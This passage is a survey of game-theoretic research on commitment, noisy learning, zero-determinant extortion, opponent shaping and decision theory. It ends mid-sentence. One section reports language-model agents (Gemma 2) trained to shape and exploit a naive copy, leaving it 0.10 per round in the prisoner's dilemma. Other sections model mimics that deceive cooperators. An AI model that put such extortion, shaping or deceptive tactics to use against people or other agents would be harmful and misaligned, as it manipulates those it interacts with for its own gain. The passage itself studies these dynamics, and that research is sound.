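Wolitzky illustrates the conflict with the battle of the sexes. Two players choose between B and O and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose B, one gets 2 and the other 1, and if both choose O, these payoffs are reversed. Each player's Stackelberg payoff is 2, but they can't both get it. When each tries to build a reputation for never giving way, one would naturally expect a war of attrition, in which both hold out until one reveals that it was not committed. The delay leaves both with less than they could have had by agreeing at the start.

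Reputation can fail even when both players want the same commitment. In another of Wolitzky's examples, each player gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Cripps and Thomas proved in 1997 that if both are patient enough and the chance of commitment is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. A more patient player is willing to spend longer convincing its partner, but an equally patient partner must be more convinced before it gives in. Because this equilibrium exists, a patient player loses the guarantee it would have against short-lived opponents, though the players won't necessarily end up in it.

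### Noisy learners against sharp ones

Even without any commitment, an agent can gain from reacting weakly to its payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, modelled pairs of learners who play the same game many times. At each step, one of them, picked at random, compares its payoff with what its other action would have earned against the partner's current action. If the other action would have earned Δ more, the learner switches with probability

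$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

No learner in the model plans ahead. The parameter β measures how sensitive a learner is to payoffs. When β is zero, the learner picks each action with equal probability, and when β is very high, it behaves like a myopic best-responder.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Couto and colleagues compared sensitivities of 2 and 5. The sharper learner defects more often and earns more. Their equations give the following results for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the sensitivities apply on a scale where mutual defection counts as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1:

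| | Partner with β = 2 | Partner with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner with β = 2** | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| **Learner with β = 5** | 1.98 | 1.21 |

The choice of how carefully to learn is a prisoner's dilemma, because a learner earns more by being sharp whether its partner is sharp or noisy, but two sharp learners earn less than two noisy ones.

The snowdrift game is different. Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares it to a shared office kitchen, where everyone wants it clean but would prefer someone else to do the cleaning. In the version that Couto and colleagues use, both get 1 if both clean, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0.1 and the shirker 1.5. With sensitivities of 2 and 16, the average payoffs are:

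| | Partner with β = 2 | Partner with β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner with β = 2** | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| **Learner with β = 16** | 0.628 | 0.727 |

When a noisy learner plays a sharp one, the noisy learner earns 0.735 and the sharp one 0.628. If the noisy learner is cleaning alone, it would lose only 0.1 by stopping, so it stops with probability 0.45 when it gets the chance. A sharp learner in its place would stop with probability 0.17. After the noisy learner stops, the sharp learner starts cleaning with probability 0.83 if it moves next, which swaps their roles. The noisy learner is less likely to reverse the swap, because it would now lose 0.5 by cleaning. Over time, the sharp learner cleans alone in about 42% of rounds and the noisy one in about 35%.

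The noisy learner earns 17% more than its sharp partner, mostly because the noise lowers the partner's earnings. It earns only about 1% more than it would if it were just as sharp.

Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve in a population that starts at β = 0. Higher earners are more likely to reproduce, and offspring differ slightly from their parents. In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity rises without limit and average payoffs fall as defection spreads. The exceptions are games where defecting on a cooperator gains little. In those games, occasional cooperation makes the partner more likely to cooperate too, which can outweigh the small payoff given up.

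In the kitchen game, sensitivity rises at first but settles at 5.58, where learners who are more or less sensitive can't invade. Sensitivity also settles at a finite level in every other snowdrift game where a player gains more by shirking when the partner cleans than by cleaning when the partner shirks.

The third case is the stag hunt, where, as in Mailath's team of workers, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates too. In one such game, sensitivity rises to 3.01 and the population then splits. One group becomes noisier and chooses almost at random, while the other becomes sharper and responds to what its partner does. The random players sometimes cooperate and their sharp partners respond in kind, so these mixed pairs reach mutual cooperation more often than two sharp players would. The split raises payoffs for both individuals and the population. It happens only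 when defection is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If cooperation is the better reply, sensitivity keeps rising and cooperation becomes more common with it.

Couto and colleagues found all three patterns in groups of three, not only in two-player games. They also tried four other learning rules. Under each, sensitivity stopped at a finite level in some games, though not always the same ones. When learners chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, any of the three patterns could occur, depending on how much weight the learners gave to the future.

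## Influencing an opponent who learns

The learners in that model adapt to their partners without planning for how their partners will adapt. An agent that does plan for this can choose its behaviour to change what its partner learns to do. Researchers call this shaping.

A naive learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. In a repeated game, its opponent's strategy determines which changes do so. The learner earns more by cooperating less against an unconditional defector, but it earns more by cooperating against tit-for-tat, and both players then gain equally. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) identifies strategies that also reward the learner for cooperating, but give most of the gain to the player who uses them.

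### Fixing the ratio of gains

Consider an endless prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a player's score is its average per round. One of Press and Dyson's strategies sets its chance of cooperating by what happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating | Change from own last move | Own gain | Partner's gain | Own gain minus 3 × partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
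| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the partner defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, a past cooperation counts as 1 and a past defection as 0. Gains are payoffs minus the 1 point from mutual defection.

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over many rounds the changes average out to zero, because they add up to the difference between the player's chance of cooperating at the end and at the start, which is never more than 1. The last column must therefore average zero too. If s_X is the player's average payoff and s_Y the partner's, then

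$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

whatever the partner does. This short proof comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's own proof works by making a determinant equal zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

The same method works for other linear relations between the two scores, as long as all four chances lie between 0 and 1. For example, a player can fix its partner's score at any value from 1 to 3, but cannot fix its own. The relation holds even if the partner has a longer memory.

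The number 3 in the equation is the extortion factor. If the partner cooperates at a constant rate, the scores are:

| Partner cooperates | Partner earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of the time | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff therefore moves towards full cooperation. At that point the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the learner averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round. The extortioner earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, averaging 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A greedier extortioner could get up to 4.33, but the learner's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero as the extortion factor rises.

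Press and Dyson simulated a learner playing against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended up fully cooperative, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that a learner always becomes fully cooperative.

Like the blackmailing machine, an extortioner gets only 1 per round from a myopic best-responder, because extortion works only on a partner that compares long-run payoffs. A partner who understands the strategy can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner has left its strategy running and is no longer there to change it.

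### Why extortion does not take over

Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that two of these extortioners earn 1 each when they meet, because each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The table compares five types, including win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1.

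| Type | Earns against an extortioner | Extortioner earns against it | Earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |

No type outscores an extortioner head-to-head, but in a large population tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift can each displace extortioners from any starting share, because each earns 3 against its own type. Extortioners can invade unconditional cooperators, but under the replicator dynamics their share stops growing at 4/9 of the population, where both types average 2.52. An unconditional defector would average 3.22 in that mixture, so defectors can then invade.

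Extortioners can nevertheless help cooperation get started. Win-stay-lose-shift can't invade a population of defectors, since it averages 0.5 against them and they earn 1 from each other. Extortioners earn the same as defectors, so their share can grow by chance. Once they make up more than about 52% of the population, win-stay-lose-shift earns more than both extortioners and defectors and can spread. Hilbe and colleagues found this catalytic effect in simulations of a similar game. Extortion lasted only in very small populations, where outscoring one's partner matters more.

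Extortion also did well when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, because extortioners then never meet each other. In one simulation, the microbes evolved faster than the hosts and gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The extortioner has to adapt slowly here. Once its partner has learned to cooperate fully, it could earn 5 by always defecting, but the partner would then learn to defect too.

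Adami and Hintze reached similar conclusions about strategies that fix the partner's score. Their example strategy holds every partner to a score of 2. It beats win-stay-lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but dies out because win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 against each other. If score-fixing players could recognise and cooperate with each other, they would displace defectors from any starting share above 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect that advantage to be short-lived, since opponents could evolve to copy the signal they use to recognise each other.

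### Generous strategies

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies generous zero-determinant strategies, which fix how the players share losses relative to mutual cooperation rather than gains over mutual defection. If mutual cooperation earns each player 3, a generous player might always fall three times as far below 3 as its partner does. It never outscores its partner, but two generous players earn 3 each, and the partner's best reply is still to cooperate.

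In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When the simulations allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

Too much generosity is risky, though. Suppose some newcomers cooperate with each other but sometimes defect on generous players. In mixed pairs, the newcomer gets d less than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, and the generous player gets L less. The newcomers' invasion threshold is then d/(d + L). By the one-third condition that Nowak and colleagues proved, selection favours a single newcomer in a large population if L is more than 2d. This agrees with Stewart and Plotkin's condition for a generous strategy to resist replacement, which in large populations requires the partner to lose at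 least about half as much as the generous player.

### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested both kinds of strategy on 60 students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a computer. A point was worth 10 cents.

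| Program | Students | Program's pay per round if students always cooperated | Program's actual pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (gains 3 times as much) | 16 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion (gains 1.5 times as much) | 14 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity (loses 1.5 times as much) | 14 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity (loses 3 times as much) | 16 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

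The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as they are mathematically guaranteed to do over a long enough game, but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance, and a third of the students facing them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

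Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Students who faced this program earned €7.65 on average, not counting their attendance fee, compared with €16.78 for those who faced strong generosity. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, which may explain why some refused to cooperate. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for students to discover that cooperating would earn them more.

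In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested these explanations against each other by having 256 students play the two strong programs. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500, and only some knew they were facing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

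Neither condition alone was enough. When students knew what they were facing, the two programs did about equally well over 60 rounds. When students didn't know, the generous program did better, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. People seem to give in to an extortioner when they have time to learn and no reason to think that refusing will teach it anything or punish anyone.

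People can also be the extortioners. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones unless they received a €10 bonus. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

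### Making extortion unprofitable

The students who refused to cooperate gave up money without changing the program's behavior, because its strategy was fixed. The same refusal can change the behavior of an extortioner that learns. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for "unbending" strategies. An extortioner facing one of these earns less the higher it sets its extortion factor. Some generous strategies are unbending.

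Take a generous partner that always falls twice as far below 3 as the extortioner does. Its rule gives s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3), and the extortioner's rule gives s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), where χ is the extortion factor. Both must hold, so

$$s_X = \frac{4\chi - 1}{2\chi - 1}$$

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff against an unconditional cooperator | Extortioner's payoff against the generous partner | Generous partner's payoff |
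|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extortioner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff will lower its factor towards 1, and both players will end up with 3. If the extortioner stays at a factor of 3, however, its generous partner gets 1.40, less than the 1.91 it could have had by always cooperating. As with the commitments in the previous section, the outcome depends on which side adapts. Chen and Fu also simulated pairs in which both sides learned, and found that unbending players could still enforce fairness if they remained partly unbending.

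Unbending players can also protect others. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies structured populations containing extortioners, unconditional cooperators and players with an unbending strategy produced by machine learning. The unbending players' share of the population stayed almost constant even as the extortioners raised their extortion factor, and their presence limited the damage extortioners did to cooperation.

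### Learners that minimise regret

Many learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to have "no regret", meaning that over a long game they do about as well on average as they would have done by always playing the best single action against the moves their opponent actually made. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much an "optimiser" can earn when it knows it faces such a learner.

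Under mild assumptions, the optimiser can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff, the most it could get by committing first. Whether it can get more depends on the learner. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they nearly always choose the action with the best total so far. An optimiser can exploit such a learner in some games, including this one, adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the optimiser's payoff first:

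| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg payoff is 0, but it can do better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, which accumulates 5 points, while Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. After five rounds of Bottom, Left has lost its lead and the learner switches to Right. The optimiser then gets 2 in nearly every remaining round, so it averages about 0.99 per round over the whole game.

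In those later rounds the learner would have earned 1 each time by playing Middle, but Middle's bad record hides this until the end. The learner still has no regret in the technical sense, because it finishes with about 0, the same as if it had played Middle or Right throughout. A stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, prevents this. It requires the learner to do well within each set of rounds in which it played a given action, so the learner can't keep choosing Right when Middle would be better in those rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't beat its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner. The optimiser also can't beat that payoff if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

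Because the prisoner's dilemma has two actions and a Stackelberg payoff of 1, an optimiser can't get more than about 1 per round from a no-regret learner. Like a myopic best-responder, this learner takes its opponent's moves as given, so it learns to defect. An opponent can't extort it, but also can't teach it to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson's extortioner exploits a different kind of learner, one that notices that its partner cooperates more when it cooperates.

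An optimiser may do worse against several learners at once than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser gets less than its Stackelberg payoff.

### Algorithms that learn to shape

Two agents that each adjust their strategy to raise their own long-run payoff rarely learn to cooperate on their own. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of these learners, starting from random strategies, in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. About 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

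McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one learner with a type that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earn about the same, and to reduce the difference when they don't. Most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, this learner begins to cooperate occasionally and eventually reaches a strategy that makes cooperation the selfish partner's best reply. It thus influences its partner without modelling how the partner learns. When learning rules themselves evolved, selfish learning often lost out if players changed their rule much more slowly than their strategy, but it had the advantage if both changed at similar rates.

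Other algorithms shape their opponents deliberately, in order to raise their own payoff. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trace the approach to a 2018 method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA adjusts θ₁ to raise

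$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

The added term is the opponent's next learning step, and η sets its size. That step depends on θ₁, so LOLA accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns. When two LOLA agents trained together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule, looks only one step ahead, and relies on very noisy estimates.

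Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, avoids these problems by learning from experience. It treats a series of games as one larger game, in which the opponent updates its strategy after each game and the shaper tries to maximise its total payoff over the series. It outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that allows for the fact that opponents learn from many noisy trials. Its agents condition their behaviour on long histories, which contain information about how the others are learning.

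Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the M-FOS approach to language models, using two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters. The naive copy updated itself after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such games, and saw a running count of past outcomes. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
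|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (whoever gives way gets less, but a clash is worst) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (one's gain is the other's loss) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while, and slowly cut back further. Showing a naive learner a summary of past rounds did not produce the same effect.

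This exploitation is much more severe than Press and Dyson's extortion, where cooperating leaves the victim better off than mutual defection. The naive model kept cooperating and earned 0.10 per round, although constant defection would have guaranteed it at least 1. In matching pennies, a no-regret learner would have held the shaper to an average of about 0. The results therefore show how badly a weak learner can be exploited, but a better one would probably resist. The models chose each move with a single word-like token and had no chance to reason or talk.

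Shaping also helped both sides when their interests were compatible. In the stag hunt, naive pairs usually settled on the safe, low-reward choice, while every pair with a shaper reached the cooperative one. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, the naive partner learned to cooperate too and received 2.86 per round.

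*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes how a mixed pool of training partners can lead shapers to cooperate with each other. The pool contained agents with simple fixed strategies as well as other learners. Because their partners varied, agents learned to work out during a game what kind of partner they had and respond accordingly, without any change to their parameters. This made them open to extortion, and new agents trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each one's extortion attempts pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained in the mixed pool from the start also converged to cooperation, under two different training methods.

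This is consistent with the result that two extortioners earn only 1 each, because that result assumes that neither can change. Suppose two zero-determinant players with a factor of 3 meet, and one starts sharing gains above 2 instead of above 1. Its rule becomes s_X − 2 = 3(s_Y − 2), while its partner keeps to s_Y − 1 = 3(s_X − 1). Solving these equations gives the more generous player 1.25 and its partner 1.75, so even a selfish extortioner gains by softening its demands. The trained agents are more complicated, but the calculation shows why mutual extortion need not last between players who learn.

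The variety of partners matters because an agent that always meets the same kind of opponent has no reason to learn to recognise and adapt to others. If it can't do so, its partner can't influence it within a game.

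## Cooperating only with agents that decide the same way

Shaping takes many rounds, because a learner has to see how its partner responds before it can adjust. When two strangers meet only once, neither can teach, reward or punish the other. They may still be able to cooperate if each can tell beforehand, at least roughly, whether the other decides the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether this similarity is a good reason to cooperate.

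### The twin prisoner's dilemma

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its psychological twin. The two choose in separate rooms, and both know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares what its possible acts would cause. Its choice can't affect the twin's, and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so it defects. The twin does too, and each gets $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. The twin runs the same procedure, so either both cooperate or both defect. The agent cooperates, as does its twin, and each gets $1,000,000.

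An agent that follows a third theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. It also cooperates with its twin, because its cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates. EDT and FDT differ when a correlation comes from something other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene that causes cancer also makes people want to smoke. A simple EDT agent won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. An FDT agent smokes, because the gene is neither a copy nor a prediction of its decision procedure.

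FDT treats an accurate predictor much like a twin. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift for $1,000, payable in town. The driver can tell with 70% accuracy whether the traveller will pay. If being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a traveller who would refuse to pay once in town loses $700,000 on average, and one who would pay loses $300,700. While still in the desert, a CDT agent would bind itself to pay if it could, but without that commitment it would refuse once in town. An FDT agent would pay without binding itself.

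### Recognising a partner imperfectly

Exact twins are rare, so Topper simulated a population whose members can only partly recognise each other. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 6.

At the start, a third of the agents are unconditional defectors, who act as CDT agents would. Another third are unconditional cooperators, and the rest are FDT agents. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type, but only the FDT agents act on it. The signal is right 90% of the time and shows each of the two wrong types 5% of the time.

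When an FDT agent sees the FDT sign, there is a 90% chance that its partner is also an FDT agent. If so, there is a 90% chance that the partner sees the same sign. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who see the same signal make the same choice. The agent therefore estimates an 81% chance that its decision to cooperate leads its partner to cooperate, for an expected gain of 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 points. Cooperating gives up only 3 points, so the agent cooperates. After either of the other signals it defects, even if the partner looks like an unconditional cooperator, because the partner's choice is then very unlikely to depend on its own.

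The average payoffs to the type in each row are:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average in the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

An FDT agent scores 0.15 points less than a defector would against each of the other types, because it sometimes mistakes them for FDT agents. It scores 2.4 points more than a defector would against another FDT agent.

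Topper's population had 10,000 members, who met 100 random partners per generation. After each generation, 1% died and were replaced, and 0.1% switched to a random type. Members with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. FDT agents came to dominate, and they also did well in six runs with randomly drawn payoffs.

### The share at which cooperation starts

FDT agents don't cooperate if they are too rare, because most of the partners who seem to be FDT agents are then defectors whom they have misread. Suppose a share f of the population are FDT agents, everyone else defects, and signals have accuracy p. An agent sees the FDT sign on a real FDT agent with probability fp, and on a defector with probability (1 − f)(1 − p)/2. Since cooperating costs 3 and is worth 6 to the partner, it pays only if the chance that the partner's choice goes with the agent's own is above one half:

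$$\frac{fp}{fp + (1-f)(1-p)/2}\times p > \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{f}{1-f} > \frac{1-p}{2p\,(2p-1)}$$

| Accuracy of the signal | Share of FDT agents needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 65% | 47% |
| 60% | 62.5% |

Below these shares, FDT agents always defect and earn the same as defectors. Above them, they earn more.

This explains what Topper found with weaker signals. When FDT agents started as a third of the population, they always defected at an accuracy of 60% or less, but eventually took over at about 65%. In both cases the unconditional cooperators died out early, leaving a population split about evenly between FDT agents and defectors. A half share is enough at 65% accuracy, but not at 60%.

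The formula doesn't fit another of Topper's runs, which began with about nine defectors for every FDT agent. FDT agents won in the end, but they began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal. With mutation switched off, the ratio stayed near 9:1. Topper says this run returned to the original settings, but with 90% accurate signals, an initial share of 10% would already be above the threshold, and FDT agents would have spread without mutation. Signals of about 65% accuracy would explain the results, so the run probably used the weaker signals.

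### Adding a mimic

Topper concludes that an FDT agent can do better than a CDT agent but never worse. This is true in that population, but it depends on defectors giving off different signals from FDT agents.

Suppose a mimic gives off the same signals as an FDT agent but always defects. FDT agents cooperate with it 90% of the time, so it earns 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 against them, while they earn only 6.7 from each other. Against a mimic, another mimic earns 4 and an FDT agent earns 1.3. The mimic is 2.7 points ahead in both cases, so it spreads however rare or common it is.

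FDT agents in this model know how common each type is, so they eventually stop cooperating. They cooperate only if more than 5/9 of the partners who show the sign are genuine, because 5/9 × 0.9 is one half. If misread defectors are rare enough to ignore, cooperation ends once mimics exceed 4/9 of those showing the sign. Just before that point, mimics average 7.0 and FDT agents 4.3. Afterwards everyone gets 4. If chance later brings the mimics' share back below 4/9, cooperation resumes and the mimics benefit again.

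A defender of FDT could reply that an agent should predict its partner's action instead of identifying the partner's type. A signal that accurately revealed that action would expose the mimic. Topper discusses both kinds of signal, but the prisoner's dilemma simulation uses signals of type.

Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace the general idea to a 1990 paper by the economist Arthur Robson, who called it the "secret handshake". Newcomers send a signal that the existing population ignores. They act like everyone else when they meet the old types, but coordinate on the better outcome when they meet each other. If they recognise each other perfectly, they can spread among defectors however small their initial share, because they never cooperate with a defector. Heller and Mohlin note that the handshake can fail if the existing population already uses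 every available signal, or if it responds to the new one in a way that hurts the newcomers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mimic that learns the handshake earns 10 from each newcomer it deceives. In Mailath's team of workers, a mimic gains nothing, because low effort yields less than working hard with the others. A handshake can therefore move a population permanently to the better outcome if cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, but in a social dilemma the handshake needs protection from mimics.

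### Constrained maximisers and signs that are hard to fake

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" always chooses the act that benefits it most, given what others do. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates if it expects its partner to do the same. Gauthier argued that people can judge each other's dispositions well enough that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser.

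How well they need to read each other depends on how common constrained maximisers are. Let r be their share of the population, m the rate at which they cooperate with each other, and e the rate at which straightforward maximisers trick them into cooperating. With Topper's payoffs, the averages are

- for constrained maximisers, 4 + 3rm − 3(1 − r)e
- for straightforward maximisers, 4 + 6re

Constrained maximisers earn more if

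$$\frac{m}{e} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

Constrained maximisers must cooperate with each other more than three times as often as others trick them if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as often if they make up only a tenth. In Topper's simulation the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which is enough for any share above 1/17, or 5.9%. FDT agents start cooperating only at 6.5%, because each counts only the partners who have seen the same signal as it has. If others can mimic constrained maximisers perfectly, they trick them as often as constrained maximisers cooperate with each other, and no share is large enough.

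Critics of Gauthier have objected that the benefits come from seeming to be a constrained maximiser, so a rational agent would prefer to seem like one and then defect. It may also be rational to acquire a disposition even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Cooperating could be such an act, since defecting still brings 3 points more once the partner has decided. Two constrained maximisers who expect each other to defect will also both defect, and neither will have misjudged the other, so the disposition allows cooperation without guaranteeing it.

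In 1987 the economist Robert Frank proposed emotions as an answer to the problem of false appearances. Guilt, for example, shows in ways that are hard to control, such as blushing, so a conscience can be worth having because others can see it. In Topper's population, such a sign would keep mimics out if faking it lowered their payoff by more than 2.7 points per meeting.

Frank also considered the case where inspecting a partner takes effort. Suppose inspection reliably reveals a mimic and lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.3. It saves a cooperator 3 points whenever the partner is a mimic, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10% of partners are mimics. With Topper's payoffs and no other errors, the population can settle at 10% mimics and 90% cooperators, with 5/9 of the cooperators inspecting. Both types then average 6.4. Some mimics survive because cooperators have no reason to inspect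 once the share of mimics falls below 10%.

### When deception evolves too

A sign that is hard to fake may become easier to fake, since mimics gain from getting better at it. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent in their model has a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a small penalty. An agent knows a lower-level partner's preferences and can make that partner believe anything about what the agent will do. Agents at the same level can see each other's preferences.

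For almost all payoffs, a population in this model is stable only if everyone takes the action that is best for all when all take it, and that action is also the best reply to itself. High effort in Mailath's team meets both conditions. Agents of the lowest level are then enough, because deception gains nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails the second condition, so no population is stable. Newcomers who recognise each other can invade a population of defectors, and newcomers who deceive can invade one of cooperators.

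This kind of cooperation depends on agents of equal sophistication being able to read each other. When Heller and Mohlin removed that ability, universal defection became stable in the prisoner's dilemma. When they let preferences depend on the partner's type, they found that several levels of sophistication can coexist in Hawk-Dove games, with each type cooperating only with its own kind and higher types exploiting lower ones.

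### Meeting one's own kind without recognising it

Cooperators don't need a sign if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because relatives live close together. Heller and Mohlin exclude this by pairing agents at random, but they mention a 2013 result by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who studied it with unobservable preferences.

Alger and Weibull considered agents who are partly selfish and partly moral. Let π(x, y) be an agent's payoff when it does x and its partner does y. A partly moral agent acts to raise

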